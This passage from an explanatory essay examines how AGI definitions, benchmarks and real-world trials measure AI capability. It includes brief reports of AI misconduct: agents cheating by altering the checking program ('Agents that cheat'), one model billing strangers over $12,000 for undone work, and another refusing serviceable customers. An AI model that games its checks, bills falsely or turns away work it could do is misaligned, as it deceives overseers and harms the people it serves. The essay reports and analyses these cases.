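| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
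| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its total says little about the models of late 2026. The profile is still useful for showing how much depends on the method of adding up. Equal weights are simple, but nothing in the definition requires them:

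| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 27% | 57% |
| Double weight for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics | 35% | 66% |
| Double weight for the three kinds of memory | 25% | 50% |
| Without vision, hearing and speed | 34% | 63% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so one zero makes the whole result zero. If GPT-5 had scored 1 out of 10 instead of 0 for long-term memory storage, its ordinary total would have risen from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would have risen from 0% to about 49%.

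An ordinary average suits abilities that can replace one another, while a geometric mean suits abilities that a system needs all at once. Real work falls between the two. An assistant that can't store new memories can still translate a letter perfectly, but it would struggle in a job that takes months to learn. GPT-5's total of 57% therefore doesn't mean that it could do 57% of what an educated adult can do, or that it was 57% of the way to AGI.

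Factor analysis can't determine the right weights either, because it gives weight only to abilities on which models differ. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. If every model did, the scores would not vary and that ability would have no influence on the first component, however essential it might be.

### One claim under rival definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares what several definitions imply for one claim: that generative AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it reaches these results:

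| What the definition measures | Is the system AGI? |
|---|---|
| Performance on a chosen set of tasks | Yes, if the set counts as broad enough |
| Ability to replace human workers | Undecided without evidence from the labour market |
| Level of performance and generality (*Levels of AGI*) | Only "emerging" |
| Full range of an educated adult's abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No, mainly because of memory |
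| Efficiency in learning new skills (Chollet) | No, because of low ARC-AGI-2 scores |

The performance definition and that of Hendrycks and colleagues can both use a well-educated adult as the standard, but the first requires a system to beat that adult on many tasks, while the second requires it to match the adult on every ability. Someone who announces that AGI has arrived can therefore cite the stricter definition but apply the easier test.

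A single researcher, J. E. Aguilera Briones, chose the definitions and judged the results, and other evaluators might classify some results differently. The "no" on learning efficiency also relied on ARC-AGI-2 scores from 2025, which the 2026 competition winner far exceeded. That removes the stated reason for the "no", though Chollet's definition covers far more than one family of puzzles. The verdict on memory depends on whether a system can store what it learns and use it later, which a higher puzzle score doesn't show.

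## Audits of benchmarks: what a score can and cannot support

Flaws in individual tests carry over into a combined score, so researchers have also audited the tests. Most audits examine construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The same scores on a set of arithmetic word problems may be a valid measure of school arithmetic but a poor measure of general reasoning, so validity depends on what someone claims the scores show.

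### Can any dataset stand for general ability?

Raji, Bender and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), argued that no dataset can measure general ability. The title refers to a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. Its rooms are arbitrary (one is for carrots), and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues think it is just as misleading to present benchmarks as tests of general "visual understanding" or "language understanding", because any dataset is finite, specific and tied to a context. They set aside artificial general intelligence, but their argument applies even more strongly there, since general intelligence covers more than vision or language.

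Their main examples are ImageNet and GLUE. ImageNet's creators took its categories from an existing dictionary database. In one version, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 2% from China and India together. GLUE's creators asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and chose among them largely by practical criteria such as licensing. Even so, companies cited such scores as evidence of general progress. When Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, in 2021, the company called it "an important milestone toward general AI".

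A finite sample often supports a general claim, as when pollsters interview a thousand people to learn about millions. Suppose someone lists 20,000 tasks that office workers do, draws 400 at random and finds that a system completes 70% of them. The system's success rate on the whole list is then probably within about 4.5 percentage points of 70%. This inference works because the tester defined a population of tasks and drew from it at random.

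This reply refutes the argument from finiteness, but it doesn't apply to GLUE or ImageNet, whose creators did neither. It also can't support a claim about all tasks, because nobody has a list of all tasks to sample from. A well-drawn sample can support a claim only about the population it came from, which can be broad but must be defined. An average score also doesn't show whether a system is good enough for any one task. Raji and colleagues cite Kiri Wagstaff's example that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, while someone who plans to eat a wild mushroom might want 99% or more.

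### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often benchmark designers take such precautions. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model screened these down to 522, and 29 experts then selected 445 for review. The experts answered a fixed list of questions about each benchmark:

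| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the quality being measured | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Drew at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Among the benchmarks that define what they measure, 47.8% used a definition that other researchers contest. The percentages are approximate because the expert reviewers often disagreed. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many tests that AI companies now report.

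Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the quality they want to measure, keep other demands (such as a difficult answer format) from affecting the score, and choose representative items. They should state the limits of any data they reuse, check for contamination, and use statistics to compare models. They should also study the models' errors and explain why the test supports the claims they base on it.

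People can easily overlook whether a benchmark's problems are representative. Problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, use numbers that suit people working without a calculator, so a model's AIME score is weak evidence of how it would handle the same kinds of problem with larger numbers.

### Old questions and new ones

Researchers can check for contamination by rewriting the test questions or making new ones of the same kind. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Mondorf and colleagues found a similar drop on their new grid puzzles.

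A lower score on new questions doesn't prove contamination, because the new questions may be harder, as Mondorf's may have been. A model trained before the old test came out can serve as a control. Suppose a recent model scores 90% on the old questions and 80% on the new ones, while the earlier model scores 60% on both. The two sets are then probably about equally hard, and exposure to the old questions is a likely reason for the recent model's 10-point drop.

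Testing a model on new questions of the same kind also can't show how much it has practised on similar problems. ARC's hidden puzzles had this limitation.

### Publishing the best of many scores

On Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

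To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was due to chance, since each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If these are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. Meta's versions presumably differed, so choosing the highest scorer may also have found a better model, but chance would still have raised its score somewhat.

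Companies also gained by collecting the questions that users asked their models on the site, and those with more models there collected more. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra data did little for other tasks. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The researchers recommend that the site publish every score, including those of private versions, which would remove the advantage of hiding bad results.

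### Rankings that depend on the choice of tasks

The choice of tasks in a benchmark can change which model ranks first, even when the scores were obtained honestly. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked about 55 models by their results on every possible subset of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and nearly 60 different orderings of the top three.

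In Long Range Arena, a test of models that process long inputs, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks that Dehghani and colleagues list. It won by doing fairly well on all of them. That may suit someone who wants a generalist, but someone with one task in mind would do better with a different model.

The SuperGLUE models were all strong, and many were variants of the same design, so small differences could easily change their order. The result is good evidence that a narrow first place does not prove a method is better. It does not show that changing the tasks would put a weak model above a strong one.

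### Failures that an average hides

A stable average can hide large changes on individual questions. Let δ be the change in a model's score on one question when a tester alters the prompt. The overall score changes by the average of δ, so gains and losses cancel. The average of |δ| measures how much the individual scores changed, regardless of direction. If scores rise by 20 points on half the questions and fall by 20 on the other half, the average of δ is 0 and the average of |δ| is 20.

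In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) describes a real case in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the median change in the overall score was about 0.7 percentage points, but the median of the average change per question was about 6.8. Some of the change per question may be chance, because models can answer the same question differently each time. Still, someone who saw only the overall scores could wrongly conclude that the irrelevant text barely affected the models' answers.

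Neither average reveals the questions a model gets wrong both with and without the added text, because δ is zero for each of them. A user who cares about those questions needs the result for each one.

### Agents that cheat

Agents can also raise their scores by cheating, for example by changing the program that checks their work. An agent that honestly solves 40% of the tasks in a benchmark and successfully cheats on a fifth of the rest will score 52%, and 12 of those points come from tasks it didn't solve.

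If a second agent can also solve 40% but never cheats, it will score 12 points lower than the first, although the two are equally able. Testers can't simply use the cheating rate from one test to correct scores on another, because an agent's opportunities to cheat differ from test to test.

### Checking a score against other scores

Removing these faults would still not show that a "reasoning" benchmark measures reasoning. Psychologists have long had the same problem with tests for people. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, proposes adapting a method that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described in 1955. A nomological network is a set of predicted relations between an ability, the tasks that belong to it and other abilities. For reasoning, the method works like this:

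1. Researchers list the tasks that make up reasoning, such as continuing sequences and solving logic problems. They also predict how reasoning should relate to other abilities. In people, for example, it should go with working memory but be largely independent of emotional intelligence.
2. They build a benchmark for each task and check that it agrees with other benchmarks for the same task.
3. They combine the task scores into a reasoning score, test many models, and compare the correlations with the predictions.
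4. If the two disagree, they revise the benchmarks or the network.

With this method, researchers don't have to prove that a language model contains a real thing called reasoning. But the last step is difficult because a failed prediction doesn't show whether the test or the theory is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature. The theory could also be wrong, though, because the network comes from research on people, and abilities that occur together in people may not occur together in language models.

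In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. If benchmarks measure what their names suggest, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't. When the researchers predicted which individual questions each model would get right, treating reasoning and knowledge as one ability worked about as well as treating them as two.

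Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Some tests seemed to measure the wrong thing. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?", where the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their results on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests.

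These findings don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability in a language model, because the models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion weights and larger models tend to do better on both kinds of test. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for general ability. But the results create a problem for Freiesleben's method, because a predicted positive correlation is easy to confirm when almost all capability scores rise together. Predictions that two scores will be unrelated, or will diverge after a particular kind of training, are much less likely to be confirmed by chance.

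### From the test to new cases

A valid measure of an ability may still be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. Reynolds calls an inference "projectible" if the evidence justifies extending it from the observed cases to particular new ones. The idea comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose every emerald seen so far is green. Those observations fit the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but they fit equally well the hypothesis that emeralds are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise, so we can't tell from them which is true.

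A benchmark score can have more than one explanation. If a model answers legal questions correctly from documents supplied with them, it may be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at questions that come with the right documents. More questions of the same type can't show which is true. The tester has to change the condition that may explain the score, for instance by making the model find the documents itself.

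A claim about real use often combines results from several studies, and it can be false even when each study is correct. In a hypothetical example from Reynolds, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly from supplied documents, and lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own sources. Neither study tested for missing cases, so the two results together don't show that the final documents are safe. If the product misses an essential case in 20% of drafts, and the lawyers check only the citations they see, a fifth of the final documents will be wrong.

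To find such gaps, Reynolds compares the end of one study with the start of the next on five points: the system tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. For example, GPT-6.2's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 supports a prediction about further games made under the same rules. A prediction about how fast the model would learn an unfamiliar office program needs new evidence, because the cases, the outcome and probably the harness are different.

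A company can often avoid the problem by testing the complete system on a sample of its own work. It can then base its decision on that test instead of the benchmark, but the test does not show that the benchmark measures general ability. Showing that would require testing many systems on the same work and checking whether their benchmark scores predict the results.

### Rating what each question requires

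Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to make such predictions possible by describing what each question demands. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, learning and abstraction, and several kinds of knowledge. A language model rates each question on each scale from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

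The researchers rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. To measure a system, they run it on these questions, plot its success rate against the level of demand on each scale, and use the curve to determine its ability on that scale. In a simplified example, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a new question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The method predicts failure because the question's demand on the second scale is 4 and the system's ability is only 2. For more accurate predictions, the researchers train a separate program on the demand ratings and the system's past results.

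Hernández-Orallo, who also worked on this method, had earlier used a single difficulty curve, which can't distinguish a specialist from an unreliable generalist. With separate scales, the specialist would have high ability on some and low on others.

The ratings also show difficulty that has little to do with the ability being tested. If a model gets each simple addition right 95% of the time, it will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. A test that requires all ten looks much harder, even though each addition is as simple as before. Zhou and colleagues rate this as "volume". They also rate how unusual each question is, to help identify when a model succeeds because the question is familiar. They found that many benchmarks make demands their designers didn't intend, or include too few levels of difficulty in what they were meant to test.

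Across 15 language models, the demand ratings predicted success on individual questions better than methods based on the question's text. The advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks not used to train the prediction program. This is direct evidence that researchers can use benchmark results to predict performance on new tasks, which an ordinary average does badly. However, the new tasks came from the same collection of rated benchmarks. A job might also make demands that none of the scales covers, such as keeping a client's trust for a year. The method could then predict success where the system would fail.

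### What imperfect benchmarks are good for

Defenders of benchmarks can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that the scores are useful for ranking models. Even a test with a misleading name can help a buyer choose between a strong model and a weak one. The agreement between capability tests that troubled Desai and colleagues supports this argument, because a model that ranks high on one test usually ranks high on others. This was true of models released before October 2024 and of later ones. Ruan and colleagues also used a summary of ordinary benchmarks to predict GPT-4's performance on agent tests.

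Some evidence also suggests that a test can remain useful after heavy use. Dehghani and colleagues cite studies in which researchers built new test sets for well-known image benchmarks, or examined machine-learning competitions, and found less overfitting than theory had led them to expect. Those studies predate models trained on much of the web, so they provide little evidence about contamination in pretraining. But they are a reason not to assume that all gains from years of competition on one test are meaningless.

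High scores can also reflect real improvement. For example, leaked answers can't explain the sharp rise in winning scores on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Practice on similar puzzles may have produced much of that gain, in which case the improvement would be real but narrower.

As models approach a perfect score, a test gets worse at ranking them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) uses a standard formula for how much a task reveals about ability, p(1 − p), where p is the chance that an agent solves it. The value is 0.25 when p is 50% but about 0.05 when p is 95%, so telling two similar agents apart takes about five times as many tasks at 95%. The paper therefore tries keeping only the tasks that agents solve in 30% to 70% of attempts. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) similarly looks for small collections of datasets that preserve the ranking from a large collection.

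These methods can reduce the work of ranking models, but they can't show how close the top model is to general intelligence. A ranking only requires that better models tend to score higher, while estimating that distance also requires knowing how much of general ability the test covers. DeBERTa's result on SuperGLUE was a real gain on eight English-language tasks, and it ranked the model above its predecessors on them. But the score could not show whether success on those tasks went with success on very different ones, and calling the result a milestone toward general AI required evidence that it did.

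## Performance in real work and research as a check on benchmark scores

A test has predictive validity if its scores predict results outside the test. Universities check this for an admission test by comparing students' scores with their later grades. For AI, benchmark scores should be compared with performance on work that nobody designed as a test. Burnham (2026), in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, also wants a good benchmark to show more than whether AI can do one specific task.

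A score can predict which system will do better without showing how well it will do. Here are invented results for four systems:

| System | Benchmark score | Freelance jobs a client would accept |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 2% |
| B | 70% | 3% |
| C | 80% | 5% |
| D | 90% | 8% |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.98, so a buyer could use the benchmark to choose between these systems. But the benchmark scores are far higher than the share of jobs the systems can complete. System D scored 90%, yet a straight line fitted to the four results predicts that even a system with a perfect score would complete only 9.5% of the jobs. A measure of generality also has to predict performance well in many kinds of work, and the 2026 results differ greatly from one kind to another.

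### Open problems in mathematics

In October 2026, OpenAI released a model's results on about 4,000 open problems in mathematics. The model solved or made progress on 372. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. One of these solutions shows that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known this for whole-number solutions since 1970.

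djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the six months before December, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. The Riemann hypothesis fell on November 20 to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models.

These results are excellent evidence of novelty. Nobody knew the answers, so they could not have leaked into the training data, and mathematicians had posed the problems for their own reasons. The success was also partly predictable from test scores. OpenAI and Google DeepMind models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025, about a year before the wave of solutions.

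The solutions also vary in kind. Only 78 of the 372 October results are counterexamples, though a computer might be expected to do best at finding these, since a single one can disprove a general statement. djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

A reaction by the mathematician Roman Sauer in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) gives an example of transfer. Sauer found a favourite technique in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. The solutions drew on two papers that had already used it in an unexpected setting, so the model may have learned from them that it was worth trying elsewhere, but applying it to both problems was still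 a considerable achievement.

It is sometimes hard to tell how much of a solution came from the AI. djbinder's account includes problems that people solved with heavy AI assistance. Epoch AI's *open problems* benchmark credits AI only if it unambiguously contributed the core ideas. Epoch AI withheld credit for one solution because its authors could not separate their reasoning from the AI's. Attribution is less of a concern for the October release. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of the results.

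### The advantage of automatic checking

A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. Automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easier. It also helps with solving a problem, because a system can make hundreds of attempts and the checker can pick out a correct proof.

Repeated attempts probably don't explain most of the October results. Leech and colleagues report that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. That allows fewer attempts than OpenAI's earlier use of 10,000 agents on one problem. Training on checkable problems may explain much more of the model's skill. If so, the model would have less of an advantage in fields where checking is hard.

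Large software changes are also relatively easy to check. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* describes a case from Anthropic's launch of Fable 5. The payments company Stripe used the model to make a change throughout 50 million lines of code in one day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. In this kind of work, the old program largely defines what the new one should do, so engineers can run the same tests on both, whereas a developer designing a new product has no earlier version to compare it with.

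The October results span fields as different as number theory and geometry, but every output is a proof judged by the same standard. They therefore show breadth within mathematics but provide little evidence about other kinds of work, such as finding customers.

A solved problem also does not immediately become useful elsewhere. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of the October results but expected some of the ideas to have practical value once people understood them.

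### Developers and freelance projects

In early 2025, the research organization METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers. They worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

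The random assignment makes this good evidence that AI slowed these developers down, even though the models scored well on coding tests at the time. But the developers had years of experience with their projects, so they probably had less to gain from AI than newcomers would. Their mistaken impressions are also a reason to be cautious about estimates of time saved, including Stripe's, when nobody has measured how long the same work takes without AI.

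In METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new participants took 4% less, although the margins of error for both groups included no effect. Some developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. This probably removed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most, so METR thought the true saving was likely to be larger. The slowdown METR found in 2025 is therefore poor evidence about current tools.

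The Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests whether AI can complete whole projects on its own. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

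Manus, the best agent at launch, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%. GPT-5 scored 57% under the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, so that score was a very poor guide to the share of freelance projects it could complete. However, the index gives no credit for work that is nearly good enough, and a small flaw can make a long project unacceptable. The index results also predate the models of 2026, so they can't show how many of the projects those models could finish.

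### Agents running businesses

To make money, an agent has to find something people want and persuade them to pay for it, and no program can check in advance whether an idea will work. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the most recent trial, in which three of the strongest models available each started five businesses on November 30, with $1,000 for each business. The agents could use a bank account, a browser, email and advertising, but could not contact strangers to sell to them. They had to deliver each product within 24 hours.

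The original results, from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, show that all 15 businesses lost money. Combining them with the revenue figures in Faisal's report gives the following totals:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,282 | $256 |

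The ranking is misleading because a model that did nothing would have lost no money and come first. GPT-6.2 came close to doing nothing. It spent little on advertising and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away customers it could have served. Fable 5.2 lost more, but it found customers for four of its five businesses, including one that sold same-day funeral programmes.

About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable 5.2's advertisements bought something, whereas about 4% is typical for businesses run by people. At 4%, with the same spending and average sale, Fable 5.2 would have nearly broken even, with revenue of about $1,642 and costs of $1,711. This supports Andon Labs' view that models are getting close to running a profitable business, although the figures leave out the cost of running the models.

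The trial is good evidence that these models could not reliably make a quick profit. It does not show how far behind people they were, because it had no human comparison group and many people would also lose money in the first 77 hours of a new business.

An earlier trial had more serious failures. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that seven models, each with $300 and a computer, made no revenue in 72 hours. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Meta's Muse put itself to sleep for over 40 hours. The models' only goal was to make as much money as possible, and they had fewer rules than those in Andon Labs' trial, so some of this behaviour may reflect poor instructions as well as poor judgment.

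Andon Labs also simulates this work in *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. GPT-5.6 finished with an average of $9,619. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the same model took over a real phone app for 24 hours. It brought in no new revenue, and its cash fell from $350 to $250.50. It made several useful changes to the app's code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers.

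The one-day trial was too short to compare with a simulated year, and the businesses were different, but it suggests that a simulation can omit the hardest part of a job. GPT-5.6 had also solved open problems in mathematics by then, but this did not help it find buyers, and it might not help many human mathematicians either.

### Is the gap widening?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They are testing AI on long, messy tasks and plan to repeat the tests as models improve. In an early test, agents wrote AI research papers, which expert reviewers firmly rejected.

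METR's November 2026 update to its time-horizon measurements also found weaker results on tasks that require judgment. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and had found that the length of tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months. The update added open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

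These results show that models are behind on such tasks, but one round of testing cannot show that the gap is growing. Todd (2026) argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that many people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check and is improving fast on nearly all of them. Todd also thinks skill carries over from checkable tasks, though in experiments on smaller models, training on mathematics produced uneven gains in other areas.

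The dispute depends partly on how we measure the gap. Suppose models can now complete checkable tasks that take a person 64 hours, but open-ended tasks of only one hour. The length of checkable tasks doubles every four months:

| | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks at the same pace | Open-ended tasks at half the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 64 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| In a year | 512 hours | 8 hours | 2.8 hours |
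| How far behind in a year | | 24 months | 30 months |

At the same pace, the gap grows from 63 hours to 504, yet open-ended performance stays two years behind. This could be called a growing chasm by Kapoor and colleagues or a steady delay by Todd. Testers need to repeat the same open-ended tasks over several years and measure the delay in months to find out whether open-ended performance is falling further behind.

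Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, drew a different conclusion from the advance in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and that automated research will then produce AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

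In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees that today's models learn poorly, which makes them less productive in real jobs. Patel's forecast requires only that AI become good enough at AI research to find better ways of building AI, so it is compatible with the business losses and does not depend on today's models already being general. METR's failed test of designing evaluations is more relevant because designing evaluations is part of AI research. It counts against Patel's suggestion that AI might match the best researchers within a couple of months, but much less against a forecast of two years.

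Even if models catch up on open-ended tasks, Kapoor and colleagues expect people and organizations to limit how fast society changes. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. A future model could therefore disprove their claim about capabilities without disproving the one about society.

| Forecast | What would count against it |
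|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues: AI falls further behind on open-ended tasks | The delay shrinks, for example because expert reviewers soon accept agents' research papers |
| Kapoor and colleagues: organizations set the pace of change | AI takes over most work in many fields soon after a new model appears, with little reorganization |
| Todd: AI is a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check | The delay grows to four or five years |
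| Patel: AI matches the best AI researchers within a couple of years | At the end of 2028, laboratories still depend on people for the most important research decisions |
| Patel: AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030 | Experts in some fields still do clearly better in 2030 |

Other forecasts can be tested sooner. In the discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil expected that by 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. The games on Steam are far more varied than those in ARC-AGI-3, and folding laundry is a skill that no text benchmark measures.

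Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. The result will favour Kokotajlo's estimate by at least 2.5 to 1 if this happens and Erdil's by at least 1.6 to 1 if it doesn't, so neither outcome would settle who had judged the evidence better.
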